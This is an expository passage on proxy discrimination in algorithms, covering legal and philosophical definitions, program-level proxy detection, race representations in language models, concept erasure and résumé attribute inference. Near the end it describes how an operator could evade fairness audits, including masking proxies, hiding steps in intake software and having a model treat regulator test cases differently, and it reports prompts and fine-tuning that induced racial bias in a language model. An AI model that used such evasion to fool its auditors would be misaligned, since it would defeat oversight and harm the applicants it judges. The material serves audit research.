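Postcode has no overall effect if *c* = −*db*. The score is then *d*(*W* − *bP*), which subtracts whatever the postcode contributed to a person's wealth. Group still affects the score through *aG*. Kilbertus and colleagues allow this under what they call the benevolent viewpoint, where any influence of the attribute is acceptable unless it passes through a proxy.

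The opposite, sceptical view treats every influence of the attribute as suspect unless it passes through a "resolving variable", which depends on the attribute in a way the analyst accepts as fair. One example is Berkeley's graduate admissions in the 1970s. The university admitted a smaller share of women than of men, but women had applied to more competitive departments, and after adjusting for department they were admitted at a slightly higher rate. This answers the charge of discrimination only if the choice of department was itself fair, which the graph cannot show.

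The analyst also has to decide which features to label in the test cases, because all five are plausibly downstream of group or sex. Most people would accept height as a resolving variable for a job that involves high shelves, but they would disagree about income. The manager's motive makes no difference, because the graph is the same for both cannery lenders.

Requiring a proxy to be an effect of the attribute also excludes some convincing examples. Tschantz describes an employer who wants to avoid workers with high healthcare costs and so prefers applicants willing to gather shopping carts. That willingness is a good stand-in for low costs, even though it results from good health, which also causes the low costs.

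### History, intention and expression

Hellman sorts definitions of a proxy into three families. Statistical definitions include the one from Prince and Schwarcz. Historical definitions, which the philosopher Gabrielle Johnson defends, count a feature as a proxy if past injustice explains why it picks out the people it does. Intentional definitions count a feature as a proxy only if someone chose it to select for or against the group, as the Supreme Court required in the case about Massachusetts veterans.

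Hellman thinks that each family describes a way people use the word "proxy", and that nothing in the word favours one of them. She thinks it is more important to ask when we should treat a feature as if it were the forbidden attribute. If postcode is a proxy for race in this sense, refusing people by postcode needs as strong a justification as refusing them by race. Such a justification may occasionally exist, so finding that postcode is a proxy doesn't settle whether the decision was wrong.

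Whether a correlated feature counts as a proxy depends on what discrimination is and why the law protects some attributes. Hellman imagines an employer, Jack, who sincerely rejects race as a criterion but unconsciously rates a Black applicant as less qualified. Jack has discriminated by race if discrimination depends on the causes of his decision, but not if it depends on his own reasons. Hellman takes the causal view and argues that attributes like race and sex are protected because treating people differently on those grounds is especially likely to demean them. A feature should therefore count as a proxy if the protected attribute is among the feature's causes and using the feature sends a similarly demeaning message.

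By this standard, a hiring model that marks down graduates of Wellesley, a women's college, uses a proxy for sex. Postcode is a less clear case, but it is plausibly a proxy for race because people know the history of redlining. A university's preference for students whose parents did not attend college is not a proxy for race, even if the university adopted it to admit more Black and Latino students. The federal government disagrees. Attorney General Pam Bondi said in a July 2025 memorandum that neutral criteria are unlawful if institutions use them as proxies, intending to advantage or disadvantage people by protected characteristics.

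### Where the verdicts part

The table applies the definitions to the five cases. Hellman does not discuss height or the cannery, so the last column extends her reasoning to them.

| | Usefulness comes from group | Causal | Historical | Intentional | Expressive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Postcode | Yes | If labelled | Yes, if injustice explains the segregation | No | Plausibly |
| Income | No, or only slightly | If labelled | Yes | No | Unclear |
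| Height | No | If labelled | No | No | Probably not |
| Cannery, found by a model | No | If labelled | Yes, if injustice explains the segregation | No | Probably not |
| Cannery, chosen by a manager | Yes | If labelled | Yes, if injustice explains the segregation | Yes | Probably not |

Income counts as a proxy under the historical view, because discrimination helps to explain why members of B earn less. The view based on usefulness would not count it, since income predicts repayment mainly because people need money to repay. A lender that could not consider income would struggle to lend responsibly, which is a serious practical objection to treating every legacy of injustice as a proxy.

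The example of the two cannery lenders shows that definitions of a proxy differ on whether motive matters. US law would treat the manager's rule as disparate treatment. But an honest lender who knew about the layoffs might adopt the same rule, so it is reasonable to punish the manager and keep the rule. An auditor who has only the decisions or the model cannot tell the two lenders apart.

European law has another test, which does not depend on motive. Weerts and colleagues explain that using a feature "inextricably linked" to a protected characteristic counts as direct discrimination, which a defendant can rarely justify. British courts ask whether everyone the rule disadvantages has the protected characteristic. In one case, a swimming pool gave free entry to people of state pension age, then 60 for women and 65 for men, so among people aged 60 to 64, only men had to pay. The two-postcode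 lender's rule would not be direct discrimination under this test because it refuses 50 members of A along with 450 members of B. The EU's court has been somewhat less strict, but features with only a statistical link to a group still fall under indirect discrimination.

### What measurement can settle

Whether a system can infer an attribute is an empirical question once someone has chosen the population and the required accuracy. That choice is partly a matter of convention. Sharma notes that lenders do not generally regard credit scores as proxies, although the scores differ by group, and suggests using such accepted features as benchmarks for judging others.

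An analyst can also measure whether changing a feature changes the decision, and how much the feature's predictive power depends on group. Data alone can't establish causal claims, however. Kilbertus and colleagues prove that two different causal structures can produce identical statistics for group, features, outcomes and the best possible predictions, even though only one of them contains an unresolved influence of the attribute. Comparing approval or error rates can't distinguish the two, so the analyst has to defend assumptions about what causes what.

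Whether using a proxy is wrong is a normative question. So are some of the choices made in showing that a system uses one, such as which variables to label as proxies and how large a shift to tolerate. An auditor can report that 24 of postcode's 34 points come from group membership, but it is up to lawmakers or courts to decide whether a lender may keep the other 10.

### Optimizers without intentions

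A test of motive cannot be applied to a model that has no motives. Hellman observes that if discrimination requires a person's own reasons, machine-learning systems almost never use proxies unless a human instructs them to. Prince and Schwarcz also assume that a system cannot intend to discriminate on its own. Tschantz is more open to the idea and cites research on ascribing intentions to algorithms. An auditor can avoid this dispute by asking why training gave a feature its weight.

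An auditor could test this by rebalancing the two-postcode lender's records so that A and B are equally common in each postcode, and then retraining the model. The share of good risks would be 65 percent in both postcodes, so postcode would no longer help the model predict risk. After the same rebalancing, the cannery model would still refuse cannery workers, because they default at a high rate in both groups. Tschantz proposes experiments of this kind but warns that there is no standard way to remove a feature's link to group, and that different methods could give different answers.

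Retraining can also expose a proxy spread across many features, such as the 165 weak ones that would each pass an individual check. If they predict repayment only through their correlation with group, an auditor who restores the group column and retrains should see all 165 lose their weight. The auditor needs the training data, group labels and the lender's actual training procedure, not just the finished model.

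Definitions that depend on human understanding work poorly for learned systems. *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions* (2025) defines proxies relative to background knowledge, so a protected attribute that this knowledge does not mention has no proxies. A link found only by the optimizer would not count until a person discovered it. Hellman's expressive test has a similar gap. Refusing graduates of a women's college sends a message that people can recognise, but excluding the same applicants through a weighted sum of 165 browsing habits expresses nothing to anyone. An operator could escape such a definition by making its proxy unintelligible, which is a good reason to judge learned systems by the explanatory role of their features.

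## Proxy use: searching inside the model

An auditor who cannot retrain a model may still be able to inspect its internals. In *Use Privacy in Data-Driven Systems*, Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017) treat a trained model as a program and search it for proxy use, which they define as a step that computes the forbidden attribute and then affects the decision. The definition is deliberately broad. Using height at the warehouse could count as proxy use of sex, and a person would then have to decide whether to allow it.

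### Association and influence

An auditor can split a program into a step, *p*<sub>1</sub>, and the rest, *p*<sub>2</sub>, which takes the result of *p*<sub>1</sub> as an input. The program has (ε, δ)-proxy use if the result of some step has an association of at least ε with the forbidden attribute and an influence of at least δ on the output.

For a step with result *U* and a forbidden attribute *G*, the association is

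*d*(*U*, *G*) = 1 − [H(*U* | *G*) + H(*G* | *U*)] / H(*U*, *G*).

H is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits, so H(*G* | *U*) is the uncertainty about group that remains once *U* is known. The association is 0 if *G* and *U* are unrelated and 1 if each determines the other.

Influence is the probability that the decision changes when the step's result comes from a different person. For two applicants *x* and *x*′ drawn at random, it is

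ι = Pr[*p*<sub>2</sub>(*x*, *p*<sub>1</sub>(*x*)) ≠ *p*<sub>2</sub>(*x*, *p*<sub>1</sub>(*x*′))].

The two-postcode lender's model is a program of two lines:

1. Set *north* to 1 if the postcode is North, and to 0 otherwise.
2. Approve if *north* is 1.

Knowing an applicant's postcode leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about their group, and vice versa. The joint entropy of postcode and group is 1.47 bits, so the association is 1 − 0.94/1.47, or 0.36. A randomly chosen applicant lives on the other side of town half the time, so the influence is 0.5. An association of 0.36 may sound low for a feature that identifies group nine times in ten, and an auditor who set ε at 0.5 would miss the proxy.

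The measure counts how well the data predicts the attribute and how well the attribute predicts the data, so it picks out the part of the data that carries the attribute. Suppose a larger town has 64 equally populated postcodes, half of them entirely A and half entirely B. The full postcode reveals the group perfectly, but the group only narrows the postcode to 32 possibilities, so the association is only 0.17. A step that tests whether the postcode is one of the 32 A postcodes has an association of 1. With a one-way measure, any rich set of inputs would count as a proxy, and almost every learned model would fail.

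Both measures are averages over the population, so they can miss a proxy that affects few people. Suppose ten of the lender's 1,000 applicants belong to a club, all ten are in B, and a model refuses them and approves everyone else. Club membership then has an association of only 0.009 and an influence of 0.02, even though it reveals that an applicant is in B. Sharma's test suits this case better because it checks whether individual values reveal a person's group.

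### Four retailers and a masked lender

In 2012 the department store Target drew criticism for using customers' purchases to predict which of them were pregnant and sending those customers advertisements for baby products. Datta and colleagues use four versions of such a retailer to distinguish proxy use from correlation alone.

| Case | Who gets the ads | Are ads associated with pregnancy? | Proxy use? |
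|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit use | Customers whose pharmacy records show a pregnancy | Yes | Yes |
| Inferred use | Customers who bought products such as prenatal vitamins | Yes | Yes |
| No use | Customers picked by a mix of products that, taken together, is unrelated to pregnancy | No | No |
| Masked use | Customers whose purchases suggest pregnancy, and others who ignore ads | No | Yes |

In the masked case, the retailer hides its use of pregnancy by also sending ads to people who are not pregnant and seldom look at ads. If it balances the numbers, pregnant customers are no more likely than anyone else to get an ad, so comparing outcomes cannot distinguish this retailer from the one that does not use pregnancy. Reading the program reveals the difference, because one of its steps still predicts pregnancy and affects who gets the ads.

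The two-postcode lender can mask its rule in a similar way. Suppose 400 of the B applicants in the South have already borrowed elsewhere and will not accept an offer. The lender has their names on a list and changes its second line to "approve if *north* is 1 or the applicant is on the list".

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 450 of 500 (90%) | 450 of 500 (90%) |
| Got a loan they could use | 450 | 50 |

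The parity gap falls from 80 points to zero. If half of the 400 are good risks, like the rest of B, the lender also satisfies equalized odds, since it approves 90 percent of good risks and 90 percent of bad risks in each group. Yet the *north* step still has an association of 0.36. Its influence falls because changing it makes no difference to the 400 people on the list, but only to 0.30. The list is also a proxy, with an association of 0.45 and an influence of 0.28. It has to be related to group to cancel a group difference.

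This mask is crude, because an auditor who counted loans paid out instead of approvals would find 450 against 50 without looking inside the model. But the lender could choose a mask to suit whichever outcome the auditor counts. Connecticut's promotions in *Teal* had the same structure, with a later stage making up for the exam's unequal pass rates.

### Why the auditor has to read the program

A definition of proxy use that depended only on a model's inputs and outputs would be more convenient, because it would give the same verdict however someone had written the program. Datta and colleagues prove that no such definition can satisfy four reasonable requirements:

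1. **Explicit use.** If the forbidden attribute is an input and changing it can change the output, the model uses the attribute.
2. **Preprocessing.** If a model uses the attribute, it still does so after someone replaces one of its inputs with a calculation that always gives the same value.
3. **Dummy.** Adding or removing an input that the model ignores makes no difference.
4. **Independence.** If the inputs are unrelated to the attribute, the model does not use it.

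The proof needs only a coin toss. Let *G* be group, with A and B equally common, and let *C* be a fair coin toss unrelated to group. Let *M* be a scrambled copy of the toss, which matches *C* for members of A and reverses it for members of B. Now take a model that reads *M* and *G* and unscrambles the toss:

- Changing *G* changes the output, so by the first requirement the model uses group.
- Add *C* as an input that the model ignores. By the dummy requirement, the model still uses group.
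- *M* always equals a calculation from *C* and *G*, so put that calculation in its place. By the preprocessing requirement, the model still uses group.
- The model now reverses the toss for members of B and then reverses it back, so its output is simply *C*. It ignores *G*, and removing *G* makes no difference.
- What remains is a model that reads a coin toss and reports it. By the independence requirement, it does not use group, which contradicts the previous steps.

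Datta and colleagues respond by tying the definition to the program's text. A program that reverses the toss twice always gives the same answer as one that just reports the toss, but only the first contains a step that uses group. An auditor with black-box access cannot tell them apart, so this test requires white-box access.

The theorem does not show that every test for proxies needs such access, since someone could give up one of the four requirements instead. The chosen solution also has a drawback, because the verdict now depends on how the program is written. Suppose the retailer in the "no use" case checks whether a customer's purchases match a single list that includes both vitamins and camping gear. No step is associated with pregnancy. If the programmer had instead written "bought vitamins, or bought camping gear", the vitamin check would be a separate step, and the search could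 flag it.

### Finding, judging and repairing a proxy

The method has four stages:

1. **Detection.** An algorithm goes through every step in the program. In a decision tree, which reaches its answer through a series of yes-or-no questions, the steps are the questions and the branches below them. In a linear model, they are the sets of terms that it adds together. The algorithm measures each step's association and influence on a dataset that records the forbidden attribute.
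2. **Witness.** It reports each step that exceeds both thresholds, so that the auditor can see where in the program the proxy is.
3. **Judgement.** A person or committee, which Datta and colleagues call the normative oracle, decides whether each use is acceptable.
4. **Repair.** For each unacceptable use, a second algorithm tries replacing nearby parts of the program with constants. Among the replacements that bring the step below a threshold, it keeps the one that costs the least accuracy. It then searches again until no unacceptable use remains.

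Measuring influence exactly would mean comparing every pair of people in the data, so the algorithm estimates it from a random sample of pairs. By the formula it uses, about 18,400 pairs are enough to get within 0.01 of the exact value with 95 percent confidence, however large the dataset is.

The researchers first tried the method on the Adult income data, treating marital status as forbidden. A decision tree trained without that column relied on relationship status, which records nearly the same information. After they deleted that column too and retrained, the new tree contained a step that combined age of 31 or under, sex and small capital losses, with association and influence both around 0.1. The learning algorithm had replaced the deleted proxy with one built from three features, none of which is an obvious record of marriage. Deleting all three might have harmed the model, so the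 researchers repaired the step and left most of the tree unchanged.

The method needs human judgement to decide which proxies are acceptable. In a model that predicted contraceptive use from a 1987 Indonesian survey, low education served as a proxy for religion, and the researchers thought using it might be objectionable in advertising. A model that predicted Portuguese students' grades used short study time, a proxy for drinking alcohol. The researchers considered this acceptable because study time plainly matters to grades.

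To test detection against a known answer, the researchers trained one decision tree to predict students' drinking and inserted it at random places in another that predicted grades. The algorithm found it every time. Repair reduced agreement with the original model roughly in proportion to the proxy's influence. However, the researchers had trained or altered these models themselves, and nobody had designed them to hide anything.

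A companion paper, *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2017), applies the method to discrimination. One case is the New Haven firefighters' exam from *Ricci*. The promotion rule as a whole had an association of 0.044 with minority status, while its separate branches for lieutenants and captains had associations of 0.051 and 0.060. The researchers take this as a sign that combining the two ranks concealed part of the racial pattern, but with only 118 firefighters, differences this small are weak evidence.

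In the same paper, the algorithm repaired a tree that used relationship status as a proxy for sex. It left the question about relationship status in place and replaced a later question about education with a constant. This greatly reduced the proxy's influence, bringing it below the threshold, but did not remove the proxy. Repair guarantees only that no unacceptable step exceeds both thresholds, so the thresholds determine how much proxy use remains.

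### Proxies in linear models

A linear model adds up weighted features, and any subset of its terms could be a proxy. With 165 features there are about 5 × 10<sup>49</sup> subsets, too many to check one by one. *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models* (Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson, 2018) describes a way to search them all at once.

For a model *Ŷ* = β<sub>1</sub>*X*<sub>1</sub> + … + β<sub>*n*</sub>*X*<sub>*n*</sub>, they define a component as any sum

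*P* = α<sub>1</sub>β<sub>1</sub>*X*<sub>1</sub> + … + α<sub>*n*</sub>β<sub>*n*</sub>*X*<sub>*n*</sub>,

with each α between 0 and 1. A component can therefore include part of a term. Its association with the forbidden attribute is their squared correlation, and its influence is Var(*P*)/Var(*Ŷ*), its variance relative to the whole model's.

Partial terms matter because features can cancel each other's noise. Let *Z* be the forbidden attribute and *W* be unrelated noise, each with variance 1. Suppose a model adds two terms, 2*Z* + 2*W* and *Z* − *W*. Each term has an association of 0.5 with *Z*. Half of the first plus all of the second equals 2*Z*, a perfect proxy with an influence of 4/10.

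Influence can also exceed 1, which is a useful sign of masking. Suppose one term is 2*Z* plus noise and another is −2*Z* plus separate noise, where *Z* and each noise term have variance 1. The total is unrelated to *Z*, but the first term has an association of 0.8 with *Z* and 2.5 times the variance of the whole model.

The search represents each variable as an arrow whose squared length is its variance. The association between a component and *Z* then depends only on the angle between their arrows, so every component with an association of at least ε lies inside a cone around *Z* or around its opposite. The strongest proxy is the longest arrow that lies inside either cone and represents a permitted mixture of the model's terms.

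The longest arrow is hard to find because the problem can have several local peaks, and an algorithm may stop at the wrong one. Yeom and colleagues therefore maximise the sum of the lengths of the component's parts. This sum is never less than the component's own length, just as a detour is never shorter than a straight line. The sum is also linear in the α's, so maximising it inside the cone is a second-order cone program, a kind of problem that has no false peaks and that standard software solves quickly. If the largest sum is too small to reach the influence threshold, the model has no proxy at that level. Otherwise, the model may or may not have one, and the auditor has to measure the component the program found.

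The researchers tested this on two policing datasets, and each search took less than a second. One dataset came from Chicago's Strategic Subject List, which scored people's risk of being involved in a shooting. Among components with an association with race of at least 0.02, the highest influence was 0.23. Among those with an association of at least 0.04, it was only 0.04. Most of this influence came from one input, gang membership. When the researchers exempted that input as a justified factor, no remaining component had an association above 0.033. They did not have the police model, so they studied an imitation that explained about 80 percent of the variation in its scores. The search could have missed a proxy that contributes to the other 20 percent.

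The other dataset described 1,994 American communities. The researchers removed the columns that recorded race directly and trained a model on 90 others to predict violent crime. The model contained a proxy made from 58 features, which had an association of 0.85 with a community's racial make-up and an influence of 0.34. The most strongly associated single feature reached only 0.73. Another component had an association of 0.40 and an influence of 14.5, so other parts of the model were cancelling most of its effect.

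### Race inside language models

A neural network is also a program, but Datta and colleagues excluded large ones because they would require too many steps. Researchers who look for demographic features in language models usually search the activations for a pattern that represents race or sex, then change the pattern and see whether the model's decisions change too. The search and the change roughly correspond to measuring association and influence.

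*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) did this with models that screened job applicants. In simple tests, an instruction not to discriminate kept racial gaps in interview rates close to zero. When the researchers added realistic details, such as a company's description of its culture or a demand for the top 10 percent of candidates, gaps of up to 12 percentage points appeared, favouring Black over white candidates and women over men. The models' written reasoning never mentioned race or sex, even for 63 CVs on which one model's decision changed with the applicant's apparent race or sex.

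For models whose internals they could edit, the researchers averaged the activations for each group in a separate set of made-up cases. The differences between these averages gave them one direction for race and another for sex. During screening, they moved every activation to the midpoint between the groups along both directions. The gaps shrank to less than 2.5 points in every test and usually to less than 1. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by between 0.1 and 3.7 points, depending on the model.

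The same edit also worked when the only clue to an applicant's race was a college. The models had favoured applicants linked to Howard or Morehouse, two historically Black institutions, over applicants linked to Georgetown or Emory. The edit removed most of this gap, even though the researchers had derived the direction from cases that did not involve these colleges. This is good evidence of proxy use, in which the models inferred something like race from the college and then acted on it.

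A model can also represent race without using it. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) gave Google's Gemma-3-12B 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in whether the name was typically Black or white. The model approved 27.13 percent of the applications with Black names and 27.27 percent of those with white names. But the average difference between the model's activations for the two groups grew from near zero in the first layer to about 1,200 in the second-to-last, then dropped to about 8 in the last. When the researchers added 40 times this difference to certain middle layers, the model refused nearly all of 32 applications with white-sounding names that it had previously approved. Shifting the activations in the opposite direction had little effect.

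Tripathy and Buckmann conclude that audits of outputs are insufficient. However, their result does not establish proxy use as Datta and colleagues define it, because influence under that definition depends on differences that occur between real applicants. Multiplying a signal by 40 shows only what the model could do with it. Swapping the names, which is a change of ordinary size, altered only 22 of the 1,500 decisions, 12 in one direction and 10 in the other.

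That potential is more worrying because an operator could pass an audit with a fair model and then make it discriminate with very little work. In their other experiments, a second model searched for instructions that would lower approvals for Black-sounding names without mentioning race. The most effective one asked for "social credibility" and told the model to consider names and regional markers. It produced approval rates of 37.6 percent for white-sounding names and 10.0 percent for Black-sounding ones, while the weakest of the four best instructions left a gap of only 1.8 points. Retraining 5,888 of the model's 12 billion parameters also produced a large and consistent bias, for less than a dollar of computing.

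None of this identifies a step that a person can read, whereas searching a decision tree does. The most popular tool for finding readable steps is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, applied it to two models reading hospital notes, only 4.3 percent of which stated the patient's race. In each model, they found a feature that responded to mentions of Black patients. In the smaller model, it also responded to words about cocaine and prison. On its own, the feature predicted patients' race with an AUC of 0.63 in the smaller model and 0.72 in the larger, well below the 0.90 for postcode.

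Strengthening this feature made the models consider more patients at risk of becoming belligerent, an increase of 51 percentage points in one model and 80 in the other. Strengthening a matching feature for white patients had almost no effect. Switching the first feature off reduced bias in a simple task. When the smaller model was asked to invent patients with cocaine abuse, the share who were Black fell from 88 to 46 percent. But switching the feature off did not reliably reduce bias in more realistic tasks based on patients' notes.

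Tripathy and Buckmann also tried sparse autoencoders and found no feature for race, although their steering experiments had shown that the model contained this information. They suggest that it may be spread over many features or that their autoencoders were too small. *Tracing the Latent Threads* (2026) provides some evidence that it is spread out. In three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, Hu, Li and Gao found individual neurons associated with race and ethnicity. Reversing those neurons' signals changed some biased predictions, but substantial effects remained. Neurons that responded to explicit mentions of Black patients were associated with words such as "African", while those that responded to a patient's language or country were associated with words such as "Haiti" and "Caribbean". A search that starts from explicit mentions could therefore miss the neurons that respond to proxies.

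### An operator that does not cooperate

Datta and colleagues assume that the operator provides accurate information and does not try to evade detection. They prove that their algorithm finds every instance of proxy use, but only among the steps it searches. The companion paper acknowledges that an intentional adversary could subvert the method.

The masked lender could evade the search by moving one calculation out of the model and into its intake software. The software would check the postcode and the list, then pass on a single result called "pre-screened". The model the auditor receives would have one line, "approve if pre-screened". That input is positive for 90 percent of each group, so its association with group is exactly zero and the search would find nothing. To prevent this, the auditor would have to examine everything between the application form and the decision, including how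 the lender made the list.

The lender could also spread the proxy across many parts of the model. Each of the 165 weak features from the earlier example, reduced to a yes-or-no question, has an association of only about 0.002 with group. If a model made of many small decision trees used a few of these features in each tree, no single tree would have to exceed a threshold, even though together the trees would identify group as well as the postcode does. Datta and colleagues say their implementation does not detect many weak proxies that add up to a strong one.

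Spreading a proxy across many weak features does not hide it from the linear method, because the method searches every weighted combination of terms. It measures an association with group of about 0.01 for each weak feature but 0.62 for their equally weighted sum, close to the postcode's 0.64. An operator that wanted to hide a proxy would therefore do better with a more complicated model, for which no comparable guarantee exists.

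Training a model against the two thresholds could also unintentionally hide a proxy. The search is even more selective in neural networks, where Hu and colleagues examined only the last four layers and kept a neuron only if the words associated with it clearly matched a racial group. This filter is a sensible way to avoid false alarms, but a network that represented race in a form no person would recognise would pass the test.

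An operator who expects an audit could also add a rule for treating the regulator's files differently. An auditor could read that rule in a short program, but in a neural network it would be encoded in the weights. The auditor would have to look for it by running the model on test cases, which the model might detect and treat differently.

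## Recoverability: whether the attribute can still be read

An auditor who cannot follow a neural network's calculations can still test whether the forbidden attribute can be predicted from the material behind the decisions, such as cleaned data, a written summary or a model's activations. The auditor finds out which group each person in a sample belongs to, trains a predictor to guess the group from the material, and scores its guesses about people it was not trained on. Testing data or text this way requires no access to the model, but testing activations requires white-box access.

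Recovering the attribute shows that the information is present, not that the model uses it. Failing to recover it seems more informative. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, call an attribute "guarded" if nobody can train a classifier to predict it from a representation better than chance, and "leaked" otherwise. They prove that on balanced data, if the attribute is guarded, decisions based on the representation satisfy demographic parity and equalized odds. But while one good classifier establishes a leak, guardedness is a claim about every classifier anyone might train, and an auditor can try only a few.

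Whether an auditor can recover the attribute also depends on which part of the system they examine. No predictor could infer group membership from the masked lender's "pre-screened" result, although the lender's software used the postcode to produce it.

### Readable to whom

Suppose a model describes each applicant by two yes-or-no values, which match for every member of group A and differ for every member of group B. In both groups, each value is "yes" half the time. A logistic regression predicts from a weighted sum of its inputs, so the best one gives everyone a 50 percent chance of belonging to B, but a predictor that compares the two values is right every time.

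To describe such cases, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, measure information relative to a family of decoders, V, which contains the predictors that a particular reader could use. For data *X* and group *G*, they define the uncertainty that remains as

*H*<sub>V</sub>(*G* | *X*) = the lowest average of −log<sub>2</sub> *f*(*G* | *X*) that any decoder *f* in V achieves.

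Here *f*(*G* | *X*) is the probability that the decoder gives to the person's actual group after seeing the data. A confident correct answer costs almost nothing, and a fifty-fifty guess costs one bit. *H*<sub>V</sub>(*G*) is the same quantity for decoders that see no data. The usable information, or V-information, is the difference:

*I*<sub>V</sub>(*X* → *G*) = *H*<sub>V</sub>(*G*) − *H*<sub>V</sub>(*G* | *X*).

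The two yes-or-no values contain no usable information about group for logistic regressions, but one bit for any model family that can compare them. If the family V contains every possible function, the measure equals Shannon's mutual information.

Encryption is the clearest example. Suppose the two-postcode lender encrypts its postcode column, using a secret key and the application number to decide whether each entry is switched between North and South. Someone with the key can restore the column, which contains 0.53 bits about group. To anyone else, a good cipher makes the entries look like coin tosses, so the usable information is close to zero. Shannon's measure is 0.53 bits with or without the key, because it assumes a reader with unlimited computing power. Decrypting the column therefore creates usable information without adding any facts about the applicants.

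A recoverability result depends on which decoders the auditor tried. Xu and colleagues prove that a sample gives a reliable estimate of usable information when the family of decoders is simple enough. A richer family can detect more but needs more data and may fit chance patterns. An auditor with a few hundred group labels may be unable to test the decoders that matter most.

### Training against an adversary

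Adversarial removal builds the recoverability test into training. An encoder turns each text into a representation for a main task, while a second network, the adversary, is trained to predict the attribute from that representation. Training also adjusts the encoder to make the representation less useful for the adversary's predictions.

Elazar and Goldberg tried this on more than 300,000 tweets. The main tasks were to predict whether a tweet had contained a positive or negative emoji and whether it had mentioned another user. The attributes were gender, age and race. An earlier model had estimated race from location and dialect. Each attribute was evenly split, so guessing would be right half the time. By the end of training, the adversary was about as accurate as guessing, as if the encoder had removed the attribute. The researchers then froze the encoder and trained a new predictor on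 its output.

| Main task | Attribute | New predictor, no removal | New predictor, after removal | Main-task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emoji | Race | 64.5% | 56.0% | 67.4% → 64.7% |
| Mention | Race | 71.5% | 63.1% | 81.2% → 81.5% |
| Mention | Gender | 60.1% | 58.5% | 77.5% → 75.6% |
| Mention | Age | 59.4% | 57.3% | 74.7% → 72.5% |

The new predictor had the same architecture as the adversary and learned from the same tweets, but the encoder had never trained against it. A likely explanation is that the encoder only had to stay ahead of an adversary that was still learning, whereas the new predictor could train on an encoder that no longer changed. On tweets not used to train the encoder, the new predictor identified race even more often, 59.7 percent of the time.

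Stronger adversaries helped, but not reliably. Training against five adversaries reduced the recovery of race from the emoji model to 54.8 percent. With ten, the encoder could not learn the main task. The tweets that revealed race most consistently tended to contain rarer words, which training may not have adjusted often enough to neutralise. Xu and colleagues found the same weakness in three datasets common in fairness research, including the Adult income data. The kind of network used as the adversary in training usually failed to recover the attribute from the representations, but other kinds succeeded.

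### What linear erasure guarantees

*LEACE* (2023) uses a formula instead of training networks against each other. The formula changes a model's activations as little as possible while making their averages equal in both groups. The operator needs group labels to fit the formula but can then apply it to people whose group is unknown. Afterwards, no linear predictor of group can do better than giving everyone the same answer, as measured by any of a broad class of standard scoring rules.

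This guarantee holds exactly only for the data used to fit the formula, and it does not cover nonlinear predictors. LEACE would leave the two yes-or-no values unchanged because their averages are already equal. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) gives a similar example, in which a curved boundary still separates the groups after LEACE.

The gap between linear and nonlinear predictors can be very large. In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) applied LEACE to four image models' representations of celebrity photographs, erasing attributes such as high cheekbones. On the fitting data, a linear predictor had an AUC of exactly 0.5. The formula guarantees this, so an operator who reports that figure has shown only that the software ran correctly. On new photographs, linear predictors reached 0.54 to 0.55, while small neural networks reached 0.86 to 0.90.

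Researchers have since developed nonlinear erasers. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) reports that predictors of the attribute fall to near-random accuracy in some settings, and that the attribute becomes harder to recover as the eraser keeps fewer dimensions of the representation. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) notes that earlier nonlinear methods offer only limited guarantees of complete removal. The method in *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* matches the two groups' representations so exactly that no decoder could tell them apart, but the operator must know each group's data distribution exactly.

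### Résumés without names

Employers often remove names from résumés to hide ethnicity and gender. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (Tan, Khoo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether other details still reveal them. The researchers collected 100 job advertisements in Singapore and had a language model write one neutral résumé for each. They then made 40 variants of each résumé by adding lines about languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies. The variants represented men and women from four groups (Chinese, Malay, Indian and Caucasian), with five versions of each combination. For example, one variant for a Malay man listed English and Malay, the martial art silat and motorcycling. All résumés for the same job had the same qualifications, and there were 4,100 résumés in total, including the neutral ones.

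The language models the researchers tested recovered ethnicity with a macro-F1 of 0.925 to 0.997 and gender with 0.911 to 0.980. Macro-F1 runs from 0 to 1, penalises missed and mistaken identifications, and counts every group equally. Thirty-two volunteers did about as well, with 1.00 for ethnicity and 0.96 for gender. Both attributes would probably be harder to infer from ordinary résumés, because the researchers chose stereotypical details for the test résumés and instructed the models to guess from stereotypes.

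To find out which details mattered, they removed one kind of line at a time and tested Gemini 3 Flash again.

| Lines left on the résumé | Ethnicity (macro-F1) | Gender (macro-F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Languages, activities, volunteering, hobbies | 0.972 | 0.980 |
| Languages, activities, volunteering | 0.97 to 0.99 | 0.861 |
| Languages, activities | 0.97 to 0.99 | 0.774 |
| Languages | 0.97 to 0.99 | 0.474 |
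| None | 0.130 | 0.472 |

Ethnicity recovery fell sharply when the languages were removed, but they were the last details left. The experiment therefore shows that languages alone are enough to reveal ethnicity, but not that an employer could hide ethnicity by deleting only the languages, since a résumé that mentions volunteering at a mosque or classical Indian dance would still give strong hints. Clues to gender were spread across several kinds of detail, none of them conclusive.

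Eighteen models then acted as recruiters. In one test, each model chose between a variant and the neutral résumé for the same job. In occupations with a roughly even mix of men and women, the models chose Chinese variants 64.8 percent of the time, Caucasian variants 60.8, Malay variants 59.3 and Indian variants 58.0. All four groups were chosen more often than the neutral résumé, perhaps because the models favor extra detail, so the evidence of bias is the difference between the groups. Across all the jobs, the gap within each model between the most and least favored of the eight combinations of ethnicity and gender averaged 6.5 percentage points.

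In the other test, the models scored every résumé from 1 to 100, and the researchers counted how often each combination got the top score for a job. The average gap was 6.3 points. Chinese men had the best average rank in both tests. Indian candidates ranked lowest in the direct comparisons, and Malay women ranked lowest in the scoring. Asking the models to explain their decisions did not reliably reduce the gaps, but increased them slightly on average.

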